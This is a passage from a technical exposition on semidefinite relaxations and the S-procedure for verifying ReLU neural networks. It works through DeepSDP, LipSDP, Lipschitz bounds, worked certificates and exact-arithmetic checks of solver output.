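With more constraints the loss can be total. Pólik and Terlaky open their survey with the facts $u^2 \ge 1$, $v^2 \ge 1$, $u \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0$. Together these mean that $u$ and $v$ are both at least 1, so $uv \ge 1$. The sum to check is

$$1 - uv + a(u^2-1) + b(v^2-1) + cu + dv .$$

If $a$ or $b$ is positive, the sum becomes positive for large $u$ or large $v$. If both are zero, it becomes positive at $u = -v$ for large $v$ of one sign or the other. So no certificate exists, and the same argument rules out a certificate for any weaker claim $uv \ge k$, however negative $k$ is.

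The set of points is not to blame. The facts $u - 1 \ge 0$, $v - 1 \ge 0$ and $(u-1)(v-1) \ge 0$ describe the same set, and with all three multipliers equal to 1 the sum is identically zero:

$$1 - uv + (u-1) + (v-1) + (u-1)(v-1) = 0 .$$

As with the two descriptions of the ReLU, the wording of the facts decides what the S-procedure can prove.

### Constraints that hold on average

To see where the loss comes from, let $z$ be a random vector and take expected values in the certificate:

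$$\mathbb{E}\,q_0(z) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}\,q_i(z) \le 0 .$$

A certificate proves more than we need: if the facts hold on average, $\mathbb{E}\,q_i(z) \ge 0$, then the property also holds on average, even if every individual value of $z$ violates one of the facts. When this stronger statement is false, no certificate can exist.

The converse is also true if some point satisfies all the facts strictly. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021) prove this geometrically in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure*. Each $z$ gives a point $(q_0(z), q_1(z), \dots, q_p(z))$. The facts imply the property exactly when none of these points lies in the region where the first coordinate is positive and the others are nonnegative. Multipliers exist exactly when no weighted average of the points lies in that region, because a hyperplane then separates the averages from the region, and its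 coefficients are the multipliers.

Another example from Pólik and Terlaky shows the effect. Let three numbers satisfy

$$2.1\,x_1^2 \ge x_2^2+x_3^2, \qquad 2.1\,x_2^2 \ge x_1^2+x_3^2, \qquad 2.1\,x_3^2 \ge x_1^2+x_2^2 .$$

They then have nearly equal sizes, so their sum cannot be close to zero unless all three are, and the property

$$0.1\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2) - 1.1\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 \le 0$$

holds. Now choose one of the vectors $(1,-1,0)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ at random with equal probability. Each of them violates a fact, because one of its entries is zero. But the average of each $x_i^2$ is $2/3$, and $2.1\cdot\frac23 = 1.4$ exceeds $\frac43$, so all three facts hold on average. The entries of each vector sum to zero, which makes the left side of the property equal to 0.2. Hence no multipliers prove the property. The survey also has a counterexample with only two constraints in two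 variables.

### Shor's relaxation

For quadratic functions, the expected values depend only on the second moments of $z$. Write $Z = \mathbb{E}\big[(z,1)(z,1)^\top\big]$, and let $M \bullet Z$ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $M$ and $Z$. Then $\mathbb{E}\,q_i(z) = M_i \bullet Z$. The matrix $Z$ is positive semidefinite with a 1 in its last corner, and every matrix with these two properties is the moment matrix of some random vector. The largest average of $q_0$ is therefore the value of the semidefinite program

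$$\max_Z\; M_0 \bullet Z \quad\text{subject to}\quad M_i \bullet Z \ge 0 \ \ (i=1,\dots,p), \qquad Z \succeq 0, \qquad Z_{n+1,n+1} = 1 .$$

This is Shor's semidefinite relaxation. If $Z$ also had to have rank one, it would equal $(z,1)(z,1)^\top$ for a single vector $z$, and the program would be the original problem of maximizing $q_0$ over the points that satisfy the facts. Dropping the rank condition makes the problem convex but also admits the averages.

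The search for multipliers is the dual of this program. It minimizes $d$ subject to

$$M_0 - d\,E + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i \preceq 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $E$ has a 1 in its last corner and zeros elsewhere. Taking the product of this inequality with any admissible $Z$ gives $M_0 \bullet Z \le d$, so no certified bound can be below the relaxation's value. The two optimal values are equal for a ReLU network on a box: large enough multipliers on the input constraints and the earlier layers make the matrix negative definite, and a standard duality theorem then rules out a gap. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, write out both programs for DeepSDP, the verifier that Fazlyab and colleagues build from these constraints.

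### Why a single constraint is safe

The moment matrix also explains the S-lemma. Suppose that there is one fact, with matrix $M_1$, and that some $Z$ satisfies $M_1 \bullet Z \ge 0$ and $M_0 \bullet Z > 0$. Write $Z = \sum_j p_j p_j^\top$. Some of the vectors $p_j$ may violate the fact while others satisfy it with room to spare. Take one of each, $p$ and $q$, and replace them by

$$\frac{p+\alpha q}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q-\alpha p}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}} .$$

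This leaves $pp^\top + qq^\top$ unchanged for every $\alpha$. Since $p^\top M_1 p$ and $q^\top M_1 q$ have opposite signs, some $\alpha$ makes the fact hold with equality at the first new vector. We set that vector aside and repeat with the rest. After finitely many steps, every vector in the decomposition satisfies the fact. At least one of them has $p^\top M_0 p > 0$, since these values add up to $M_0 \bullet Z$. Dividing this vector by its last entry gives an actual point that violates the property. (If the last entry is zero, adding a small multiple of $(z_0,1)$ with the right sign makes it nonzero.) With two facts, the same $\alpha$ would have to work for both, and in general no such $\alpha$ exists.

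The S-procedure is also lossless for some larger problems. If all the functions are affine and some point satisfies the facts, the multipliers exist by the Farkas lemma, the basic duality theorem for linear inequalities. If all the functions are weighted sums of squares, treating each square as a nonnegative variable makes them linear, and the same lemma then applies. If the property's function $q_0$ and all the facts' functions are concave, a strictly feasible point is enough. Pólik and Terlaky list a case with two constraints that requires four conditions: at least three variables, no linear or constant terms, a strictly feasible point, and a positive definite combination of the three matrices. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses a version with constant terms. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (2026) treats any number of constraints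 that contain no products of different variables. The property may contain such products if it meets further conditions. Some further condition is necessary, because the S-procedure is lossy in the example above, where the three constraints contain only squares.

A ReLU network fits none of these cases, because each neuron adds a term $y(x-y)$, which multiplies two different variables and is not concave.

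The earlier remark of Megretski and Rantzer that a weighted sum of IQCs loses nothing holds because IQCs constrain whole signals, which can be delayed. If one signal follows another after a long delay, the two barely overlap, and each integral for the combined signal is nearly the sum of the two separate integrals. The integrals of a single signal can therefore come as close as desired to any average of the integrals of separate signals. A network with finitely many neurons doesn't have room to separate signals in this way.

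### A neuron for which nothing is lost

Let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x \in [-1,1]$, and try to prove $y \le 1$. The sum with multiplier $\gamma$ for the input and $\lambda$ for the sector is

$$2(y-1) + \gamma(1-x^2) + \lambda\, y(x-y) .$$

At $x = y = 1$ it equals zero for any choice of multipliers. If the sum is never positive, it has a maximum there, and both partial derivatives must vanish. The derivative with respect to $x$ gives $\lambda = 2\gamma$, and the derivative with respect to $y$ gives $\lambda = 2$. With these values,

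$$2(y-1) + (1-x^2) + 2y(x-y) = -(1-y)^2 - (x-y)^2 \le 0 ,$$

which proves $y \le 1$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$, the bound is exact. On the other side of the duality, the rank-one matrix built from $x = y = 1$ solves Shor's relaxation.

### Two identical neurons

Now let two neurons receive the same input $x \in [-1,1]$, so that $y_1$ and $y_2$ both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Their difference is always zero. With $1-x^2 \ge 0$ for the input and the exact description of the ReLU for each neuron, the S-procedure can prove $y_1 - y_2 \le \frac12$:

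$$\left(y_1-y_2-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac14(1-x^2) + y_1(x-y_1) + \tfrac12\, y_2 + \tfrac12(y_2-x) = -\left(\tfrac12-y_1+\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 \le 0 .$$

It cannot prove a better bound. Let $x$ be 1 or $-1$ with probability $\frac12$ each, and set $y_1 = (1+x)/2$ and $y_2 = 0$. The first neuron is correct in both cases, since $y_1$ is 1 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = -1$. The second neuron is correct only at $x = -1$. It violates $y_2 \ge x$ by 1 at $x = 1$ but satisfies it with a margin of 1 at $x = -1$, so the inequality holds on average. The other constraints hold in both cases. The average of $y_1 - y_2$ is $\frac12$, so every certified bound must be at least $\frac12$.

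The triangle relaxation from the introduction also gives $\frac12$ here, and this is no coincidence. If the facts hold on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}(2y-x)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,x^2 - 4\,\mathbb{E}\,y(x-y) \le 1 ,$$

so $\mathbb{E}(2y-x) \le 1$, or $\mathbb{E}\,y \le (1+\mathbb{E}\,x)/2$. This is the upper edge of the triangle on $[-1,1]$. The quadratic constraints follow the graph of each neuron exactly, but after averaging they restrict the mean values of $x$ and $y$ no more than the triangle does. An extra constraint that couples neurons with the same activation function repairs this example.

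### Two sources of conservatism

The examples separate two kinds of loss. Let $J^\star$ be the true maximum of the quantity to bound, $J_c$ its maximum over all points that satisfy the constraints, and $\bar J$ the best bound that multipliers can prove. Then

$$J^\star \le J_c \le \bar J .$$

The difference $J_c - J^\star$ comes from false points that the constraints admit, and $\bar J - J_c$ comes from the S-procedure. The table gives the three values for four small problems, and only one difference can be nonzero in each.

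| Quantity to bound | $J^\star$ | $J_c$ | $\bar J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tanh(x)$ on $[-1,1]$, sector $[0,1]$ | 0.762 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference of two identical ReLUs on $[-1,1]$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-5,1]$ | 1 | 1 | 1.125 |

The certificate for the single ReLU also applies to $\tanh$, since it uses only the sector inequality and the input set. No choice of multipliers could improve it, because the sector contains the point $(1,1)$.

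Only a fact that excludes false points, such as a narrower sector, can reduce $J_c$. A redundant fact, which the others already imply, leaves $J_c$ unchanged but may still reduce $\bar J$, because a random vector that satisfies the old facts on average may violate the new one on average. This is why the product $(u-1)(v-1) \ge 0$ could help above although it excluded no point. Because verification is coNP-hard, no polynomial-time choice of extra facts can make $\bar J = J^\star$ for every ReLU network unless P = NP.

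### Off-centre inputs

In the last row of the table a single neuron is enough to cause a loss. On $[-5,1]$ the input constraint is $(x+5)(1-x) \ge 0$, and the best certificate is

$$2\left(y-\tfrac98\right) + \tfrac14(x+5)(1-x) + y(x-y) = -\left(y-1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 \le 0 .$$

To see that $\frac98$ is optimal, let $x$ be random with mean $\frac14$ and mean square 4, and set $y = 1 + x/2$. The averages of $(x+5)(1-x)$ and $y(x-y)$ are both zero, those of $y$ and $y-x$ are positive, and the average of $y$ is $\frac98$. The triangle relaxation gives the exact bound 1 on this interval, even though its linear constraints describe the ReLU only approximately and the quadratic constraints describe it exactly. The triangle's upper edge uses the interval's end points, and bounds on each neuron's input can give the quadratic method similar information.

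The same calculation works for any interval $[l,u]$ with $l < 0 < u$. Setting the derivatives to zero at $x = y = u$ gives $\lambda = 2/u$ and $\gamma = 2/(u-l)$, and the resulting sum is never positive exactly when $l \ge -3u$. The bound $y \le u$ is then provable. For $l < -3u$ the best provable bound is

$$\frac{(u-l)^2}{8\,|l+u|} ,$$

which grows roughly like $|l|/8$ as the interval extends to the left, although the true maximum stays at $u$.

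### Conditions for exactness

Azuma and colleagues look for general conditions under which DeepSDP is exact for networks with one hidden layer. They leave out the constraints that couple neurons. Any exactness result they prove still holds with those constraints included, because the S-procedure can give them multipliers of zero.

They test whether Shor's relaxation has a rank-one solution. Following an earlier analysis by Zhang, they replace each number in the network by a vector, each product by an inner product, and the constant 1 by a fixed unit vector $e$. The solution has rank one exactly when all these vectors lie on the line through $e$. For a single neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+b)$ on an interval with centre $\hat x$, they fix the vector for $y$ and find the vector for $x$ closest to $\hat x e$. If $\hat x \ge -b$, subtracting $be$ from the vector for $y$ gives this closest vector.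 The remaining problem is to maximize or minimize a vector's component along $e$ within a ball centred on the line through $e$, and an optimal vector lies on that line.

The relaxation is therefore exact for a single neuron if the centre of its pre-activation interval is not negative. With $b = 0$ this means $l \ge -u$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the threshold $l \ge -3u$ shows. Azuma and colleagues extend the result to a layer whose weight matrix is the identity and whose input set is a box. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into one problem per neuron, and the result requires every neuron to meet the centre condition.

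They also claim that the relaxation is always exact for one hidden layer when the input set is a ball. This cannot be right as stated, because an interval is a ball in one dimension, and the two identical neurons on $[-1,1]$ and the single neuron on $[-5,1]$ are both counterexamples. The error appears to be in a step that writes the input vectors as combinations of the output vectors. The proof changes the output vectors while keeping the coefficients fixed, but the coefficients depend on the output vectors.

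The valid conditions exclude nearly every trained network, since a hidden layer normally mixes its inputs, and the paper contains no numerical experiments showing how often the relaxation is exact for the excluded networks. For an individual ReLU network, though, a user can check whether the matrix $Z$ that the solver returns has rank one. If it does, its last column contains the layer values of an actual run of the network that attains the bound, so the bound is exact. If the bound is also above the safe limit, that run is a counterexample to the safety claim.

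## Bounding the outputs of a network with DeepSDP

DeepSDP, a program by Fazlyab and colleagues, applies the S-procedure to inequalities in different vectors. The input constraints are quadratic in the network's input, the activation constraints are quadratic in the neurons' pre-activations and outputs, and the property is quadratic in the network's input and output. We have to write them all in terms of one vector before we can add them.

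### One vector for the whole network

Stack the input and the outputs of all hidden layers into $\mathbf{x} = (x^0, x^1, \dots, x^\ell)$. If the input has $n_0$ coordinates and the network has $n$ hidden neurons, this vector has length $n_0+n$. The layer equations then become a single equation,

$$\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} = \phi(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),$$

with

$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{bmatrix} W^0 & & & 0\\ & \ddots & & \vdots\\ & & W^{\ell-1} & 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{B} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I & & \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \\ 0 & & & I\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \begin{bmatrix} b^0\\ \vdots\\ b^{\ell-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

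The vector $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$ lists all pre-activations, and $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$ lists the corresponding outputs in the same order. (The bold letters have nothing to do with the plant matrices $A$ and $B$ of a feedback loop.)

Let $U_k$ be the matrix that picks layer $k$ out of the stack, so that $x^k = U_k\mathbf{x}$, and let $z = (\mathbf{x}, 1)$. Each vector that appears in a constraint is now a fixed matrix times $z$:

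$$\begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} U_0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}}_{C_{\mathrm{in}}} z, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}\\ \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}\\ 1\end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{A} & \mathbf{b}\\ \mathbf{B} & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}}_{C_{\mathrm{mid}}} z, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} x\\ f(x)\\ 1\end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} U_0 & 0\\ W^\ell U_\ell & b^\ell\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}}_{C_{\mathrm{out}}} z .$$

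### The matrix inequality and why it is sound

Let $P$ be the matrix of the input constraints, $Q$ the matrix of the activation constraints and $S$ the matrix of the property. $P$ and $Q$ contain the multipliers. Carried over to $z$, the three matrices are

$$M_{\mathrm{in}} = C_{\mathrm{in}}^\top P\, C_{\mathrm{in}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{mid}} = C_{\mathrm{mid}}^\top Q\, C_{\mathrm{mid}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{out}} = C_{\mathrm{out}}^\top S\, C_{\mathrm{out}},$$

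and DeepSDP looks for multipliers that satisfy

$$M_{\mathrm{in}} + M_{\mathrm{mid}} + M_{\mathrm{out}} \preceq 0 .$$

To prove soundness, take any input $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$, run the network on it, and put the layer values into $z$. The LMI gives

$$z^\top M_{\mathrm{in}}\, z + z^\top M_{\mathrm{mid}}\, z + z^\top M_{\mathrm{out}}\, z \le 0 .$$

The first term equals $(x,1)^\top P\,(x,1)$, which is nonnegative because $x$ lies in $\mathcal{X}$. The second term is nonnegative because the layer values come from running the network on $x$, so every neuron satisfies its constraints. The third term is therefore at most zero, and it equals the property's expression at $(x, f(x), 1)$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the property holds on all of $\mathcal{X}$.

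For the half-space property $2(c^\top f(x) - d) \le 0$, the program minimizes $d$. The proof above works for any multipliers that satisfy the LMI, so a solver that stops early still returns a valid bound if its current multipliers are feasible.

### Size of the program

The matrix has $n_0+n+1$ rows. For a box, the program has $n_0+3n+1$ variables: $n_0$ multipliers for the box, three per neuron for the exact description of the ReLU, and $d$. Constraints that couple pairs of neurons can add as many as $n(n-1)/2$ multipliers but don't change the size of the matrix. One network that Fazlyab and colleagues tested has two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Its matrix has 403 rows, and the program has 1,203 variables without coupling and 81,003 if every pair is coupled.

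Without coupling, most of the matrix is zero. An activation constraint links a neuron only to the layer before it, so the nonzero blocks lie on and next to the diagonal. The exceptions are the last row and column, which hold the linear terms, and the block that joins $x^0$ to $x^\ell$ when the property relates input to output. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, prove that a matrix with this pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices that each involve only a few layers. A collection of smaller LMIs can therefore replace the large one without changing the bound. This can greatly reduce the computation, which grows at least with the cube of an LMI's size. Constraints between adjacent layers preserve the pattern, but coupling distant layers fills in the zero blocks.

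### A network solved by hand

The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$. Its maximum on $[-1,1]$ is 1, and DeepSDP finds this value exactly. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the outputs of the two neurons, so that $z = (x, y_1, y_2, 1)$. With the multiplier $\gamma$ for the input and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ for the two sectors, the sum to check is

$$2(y_1+y_2-d) + \gamma(1-x^2) + \lambda_1\, y_1(x-y_1) + \lambda_2\, y_2(-x-y_2),$$

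and the LMI is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\gamma & \lambda_1/2 & -\lambda_2/2 & 0\\ \lambda_1/2 & -\lambda_1 & 0 & 1\\ -\lambda_2/2 & 0 & -\lambda_2 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & \gamma-2d\end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Replacing $x$ by $-x$ and swapping the neurons turns any certificate into another one with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ exchanged. The average of the two is also a certificate, so we can set $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = \lambda$. For fixed $x$, the sum is largest at $y_1 = x/2+1/\lambda$ and $y_2 = -x/2+1/\lambda$, where it equals

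$$\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}-\gamma\right)x^2 + \gamma + \tfrac{2}{\lambda} - 2d .$$

This is never positive exactly when $\gamma \ge \lambda/2$ and $2d \ge \gamma+2/\lambda$. The smallest possible $d$ is therefore the minimum of $\lambda/4+1/\lambda$, which is 1, at $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Dividing the resulting certificate by two gives an identity that one can check by expanding it:

$$1-y_1-y_2 = \left(\tfrac12-y_1+\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12-y_2-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac12(1-x^2) + y_1(x-y_1) + y_2(-x-y_2).$$

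Every term on the right is nonnegative when $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and the neurons satisfy their sectors, so $f(x) \le 1$. The inequalities $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$ for each neuron could also enter the sum, but they cannot improve a bound that is already exact. (The triangle relaxation gives 1 here too, since its upper edges add up to $\frac{1+x}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}$.)

With the optimal multipliers, the 4×4 matrix has eigenvalues $-3, -3, 0$ and $0$. The zeros are unavoidable because the network attains the bound at the inputs $1$ and $-1$, which forces the sum to vanish at $z = (1,1,0,1)$ and $z = (-1,0,1,1)$. Whenever a bound is exact, its matrix is singular, so a tiny numerical error can make an eigenvalue positive.

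### From a solver's answer to a proof

A semidefinite solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance. Suppose that for the network above it returns the correct multipliers but $d = 1-10^{-8}$. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is then at most $2\cdot10^{-8}$, which many solvers would accept. But $d$ is not a valid upper bound, because $f(1) = 1 > d$.

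An answer is a proof if the multipliers of all inequalities are nonnegative and the matrix built from them is negative semidefinite, with no tolerance on either condition. A network's stored weights are floating-point numbers, which are rational, so a program can build the matrix exactly. Any pre-activation bounds used in the constraints must also be rigorous, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

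When the solver's answer narrowly fails this test, one can often repair it. The first step is to set slightly negative multipliers of inequalities to zero and recompute the matrix. If its largest eigenvalue is provably at most some $\varepsilon > 0$, we can correct the bound for this residual. For an actual run with layer values $z$, the soundness argument gives

$$2(c^\top f(x)-d) \le \varepsilon\|z\|^2, \quad\text{so}\quad c^\top f(x) \le d + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\max\|z\|^2 .$$

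Interval bound propagation bounds $\|z\|^2$ over the input set. In the example, $\|z\|^2 \le 4$ and the corrected bound is $1+3\cdot10^{-8}$. The correction can matter in deep networks, where the layer values, and hence $\|z\|^2$, may be large.

The other repair moves the multipliers to a point where the LMI holds exactly. Raising $d$ alone may not be enough, because it changes only the last diagonal entry. Suppose we know other multipliers, with some bound $\bar d$, whose matrix has no eigenvalue above $-\delta < 0$. Since the matrix is affine in the variables, a weighted average with weight $t$ on this point and $1-t$ on the solver's answer has a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at most $(1-t)\varepsilon-t\delta$. The LMI therefore holds once $t \ge \varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\delta)$, and the bound becomes $(1-t)d+t\bar d$. For the $|x|$ network, $\gamma = \lambda = \bar d = 2$ gives $\delta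 = 2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.586$. With $t = 3.5\cdot10^{-8}$, this proves a bound of about $1+2.5\cdot10^{-8}$.

A slightly larger $t$ keeps the matrix's eigenvalues strictly below zero, so we can round all variables to nearby rational numbers without losing feasibility. We can then verify the result by Gaussian elimination in exact arithmetic, since the negated matrix is positive definite if and only if all its pivots are positive. For large matrices, a floating-point Cholesky factorization with a proven error bound takes less computation. Neither check depends on how the solver found the multipliers.

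Fazlyab and colleagues computed their bounds with the commercial solver MOSEK and did not describe a check of this kind. The numerical errors are probably much smaller than the conservatism of most of their bounds, but without the check the bounds are not strictly proven. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, include a margin in the optimization. They minimize a number $\nu$ subject to one of their matrices being $\preceq \nu I$, and accept the certificate only if $\nu < 0$. This helps if $\nu$ is below zero by more than the solver's error and the remaining LMIs also hold with a margin.

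### Other properties of the same network

Changing the property changes only $S$. To bound the gain of a network, for instance, we can ask for the smallest $\kappa$ with $\|f(x)\| \le \kappa\|x\|$. For the $|x|$ network, the sector constraints with multipliers 2 give

$$(y_1+y_2)^2 - x^2 + 2\,y_1(x-y_1) + 2\,y_2(-x-y_2) = -(x-y_1+y_2)^2 \le 0 .$$

This proves $|f(x)| \le |x|$ for every real $x$, without any constraint on the input.

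For classifiers, Fazlyab and colleagues propose in their tutorial to replace the separate programs for the competing classes with a single-LMI test that takes less computation. They first compute the largest ellipsoid centred at the unperturbed output $f(x^\star)$ that fits inside the safe polytope, then try to prove that all perturbed outputs stay inside the ellipsoid. The test fails if any output leaves the ellipsoid, even if that output is still safe.

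Engineers often clip the output of a neural controller to the limits of a motor or valve. Clipping a number $v$ to $[l,u]$ is itself a small ReLU network,

$$u - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u-l-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-l)\big),$$

so Fazlyab and colleagues append it to the controller as two extra layers. The rewriting is exact, but the extra neurons have to go through the relaxation like all the others.

### Lipschitz bounds with LipSDP

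A global Lipschitz bound $L$ can also certify a classifier. If the winning score leads every other score by at least $m$, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can change the class. The same $L$ gives a guarantee for every image, whereas DeepSDP must solve new programs for each one.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, compute such bounds with LipSDP. Take one hidden layer, $f(x) = W^1\phi(W^0x+b^0)+b^1$, and let every activation have slopes in $[0,1]$. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two inputs and $\Delta y$ the difference between the corresponding outputs of the hidden layer. The biases cancel, so the pre-activations differ by $W^0\Delta x$. Weighting the incremental constraint of neuron $i$ with $2t_i \ge 0$ and adding over all neurons gives

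$$2\,\Delta y^\top T\,(W^0\Delta x-\Delta y) \ge 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1,\dots,t_n).$$

The property is $\|W^1\Delta y\|^2-\rho\|\Delta x\|^2 \le 0$. Adding the two expressions leads to the LMI

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top}T\\ TW^0 & W^{1\top}W^1-2T\end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

and minimizing $\rho$ gives the bound $L = \sqrt\rho$. For slopes in $[\alpha,\beta]$, the top left block gains the term $-2\alpha\beta\, W^{0\top}TW^0$, and the off-diagonal blocks gain the factor $\alpha+\beta$. With more layers, the constraints of all layers enter one larger matrix.

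The original program also allows off-diagonal entries in $T$ that couple pairs of neurons, but that version is not valid. Later statements of the method, such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), keep $T$ diagonal.

For the $|x|$ network, $T = I$ and $\rho = 1$ satisfy the LMI. The proof is the gain identity above with differences in place of values. The bound $L = 1$ is exact, whereas the product of the norms of the two weight matrices gives $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2 = 2$. As in DeepSDP, a numerical solution may slightly violate the LMI. If the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix is at most $\varepsilon > 0$, then $\rho+\varepsilon(1+\|W^0\|^2)$ can replace $\rho$, because $\|\Delta y\| \le \|W^0\|\,\|\Delta x\|$.

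### LipSDP-type bounds in 2025 and 2026

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative of the upper bounds with polynomial-time guarantees, but adds that LipSDP and its descendants still scale much worse than the product of norms. Recent work has therefore focused on reducing the computation and memory LipSDP needs. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) splits the matrix as for DeepSDP, without changing the bounds. Wang and colleagues review several variants, including EP-LipSDP, which rewrites the program as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. First-order methods can solve this problem with far less memory than an interior-point solver needs.

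ECLipsE gives up the guarantee of an optimal bound and works through the layers one at a time. Let $\Delta x^k$ be the difference between the values of layer $k$ in two runs. Starting from $X_0 = I$, the method chooses a nonnegative diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ for each layer and sets

$$X_{k+1} = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_k W^k X_k^{-1} W^{k\top}\Lambda_k .$$

The incremental constraints then imply that $(\Delta x^k)^\top X_k\,\Delta x^k$ never increases from one layer to the next, as long as each $X_k$ stays positive definite. The last weight matrix and the final $X_\ell$ give the bound $L^2 = \|W^\ell X_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}\|$. ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_k$ with a small semidefinite program, so its running time grows linearly with depth and its memory use does not grow. According to Wang and colleagues, its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in practice. A faster version solves no semidefinite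 programs and instead uses the formula $\Lambda_k = I/\|W^kX_k^{-1}W^{k\top}\|$. Its bounds are usually looser, but they are never worse than the product of norms, because this choice guarantees $X_{k+1} \succeq I/\|W^kX_k^{-1}W^{k\top}\|$.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, question how much the semidefinite programs contribute. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the product of norms. For a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the product is 26.78 without rescaling. Optimizing the scaling lowers it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE reaches 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling gives a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. These figures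 are for one network, and Kuang and colleagues report that the gap nearly disappears in other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimizer.

Their second objection concerns the biases. Because biases cancel from the differences, a global LipSDP bound has to hold for every choice of biases. Consider

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b).$$

When $b \ne 0$, $g$ has slope 1 or $-1$ between 0 and $b$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. When $b = 0$, the two neurons are identical and $g$ is zero everywhere, but LipSDP still returns 1. Kuang and colleagues construct layers of $d$ ReLU or $\tanh$ neurons in which changing only the biases moves the true constant between zero and a value proportional to $d$. They argue that the resulting looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

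Restricting the inputs to a region makes the biases matter again, because they help determine which slopes each neuron can have there. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses these local slope ranges in a layer-by-layer method that allows a separate range for every neuron. But local ranges do not help with $g$ at $b = 0$ on an interval around zero. Both neurons can have any slope from 0 to 1 there, and constraints that treat them separately cannot enforce that their outputs are always equal.

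## Constraints that link neurons sharing the same activation

The bounds computed so far treat each neuron separately, even though all neurons in a typical network have the same activation function. Two neurons with equal inputs must therefore have equal outputs, and neurons with similar inputs, similar outputs. Constraints that express this can remove part of the looseness that the S-procedure introduces.

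### Two points on one curve

Let neurons $i$ and $j$ have pre-activations $x_i, x_j$ and outputs $y_i, y_j$. If both use the activation function $\phi$, then $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ are two points on the graph of $\phi$. When $\phi$ is slope-restricted to $[\alpha,\beta]$, the chord between these points has a slope in that range:

$$\big(y_i-y_j-\alpha(x_i-x_j)\big)\big(\beta(x_i-x_j)-(y_i-y_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

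Fazlyab and colleagues give each pair a multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ and add up the constraints. With $e_i$ as the $i$-th unit vector, the multipliers form the matrix

$$T = \sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top,$$

and the sum is

$$\begin{bmatrix} x\\ y\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha\beta\, T & \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}T\\ \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}T & -T\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x\\ y\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

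The entry of $T$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $-\lambda_{ij}$, and every row sums to zero. The two neurons may belong to different layers. The constraint involves only differences, so it also holds for functions that do not pass through the origin, such as the sigmoid.

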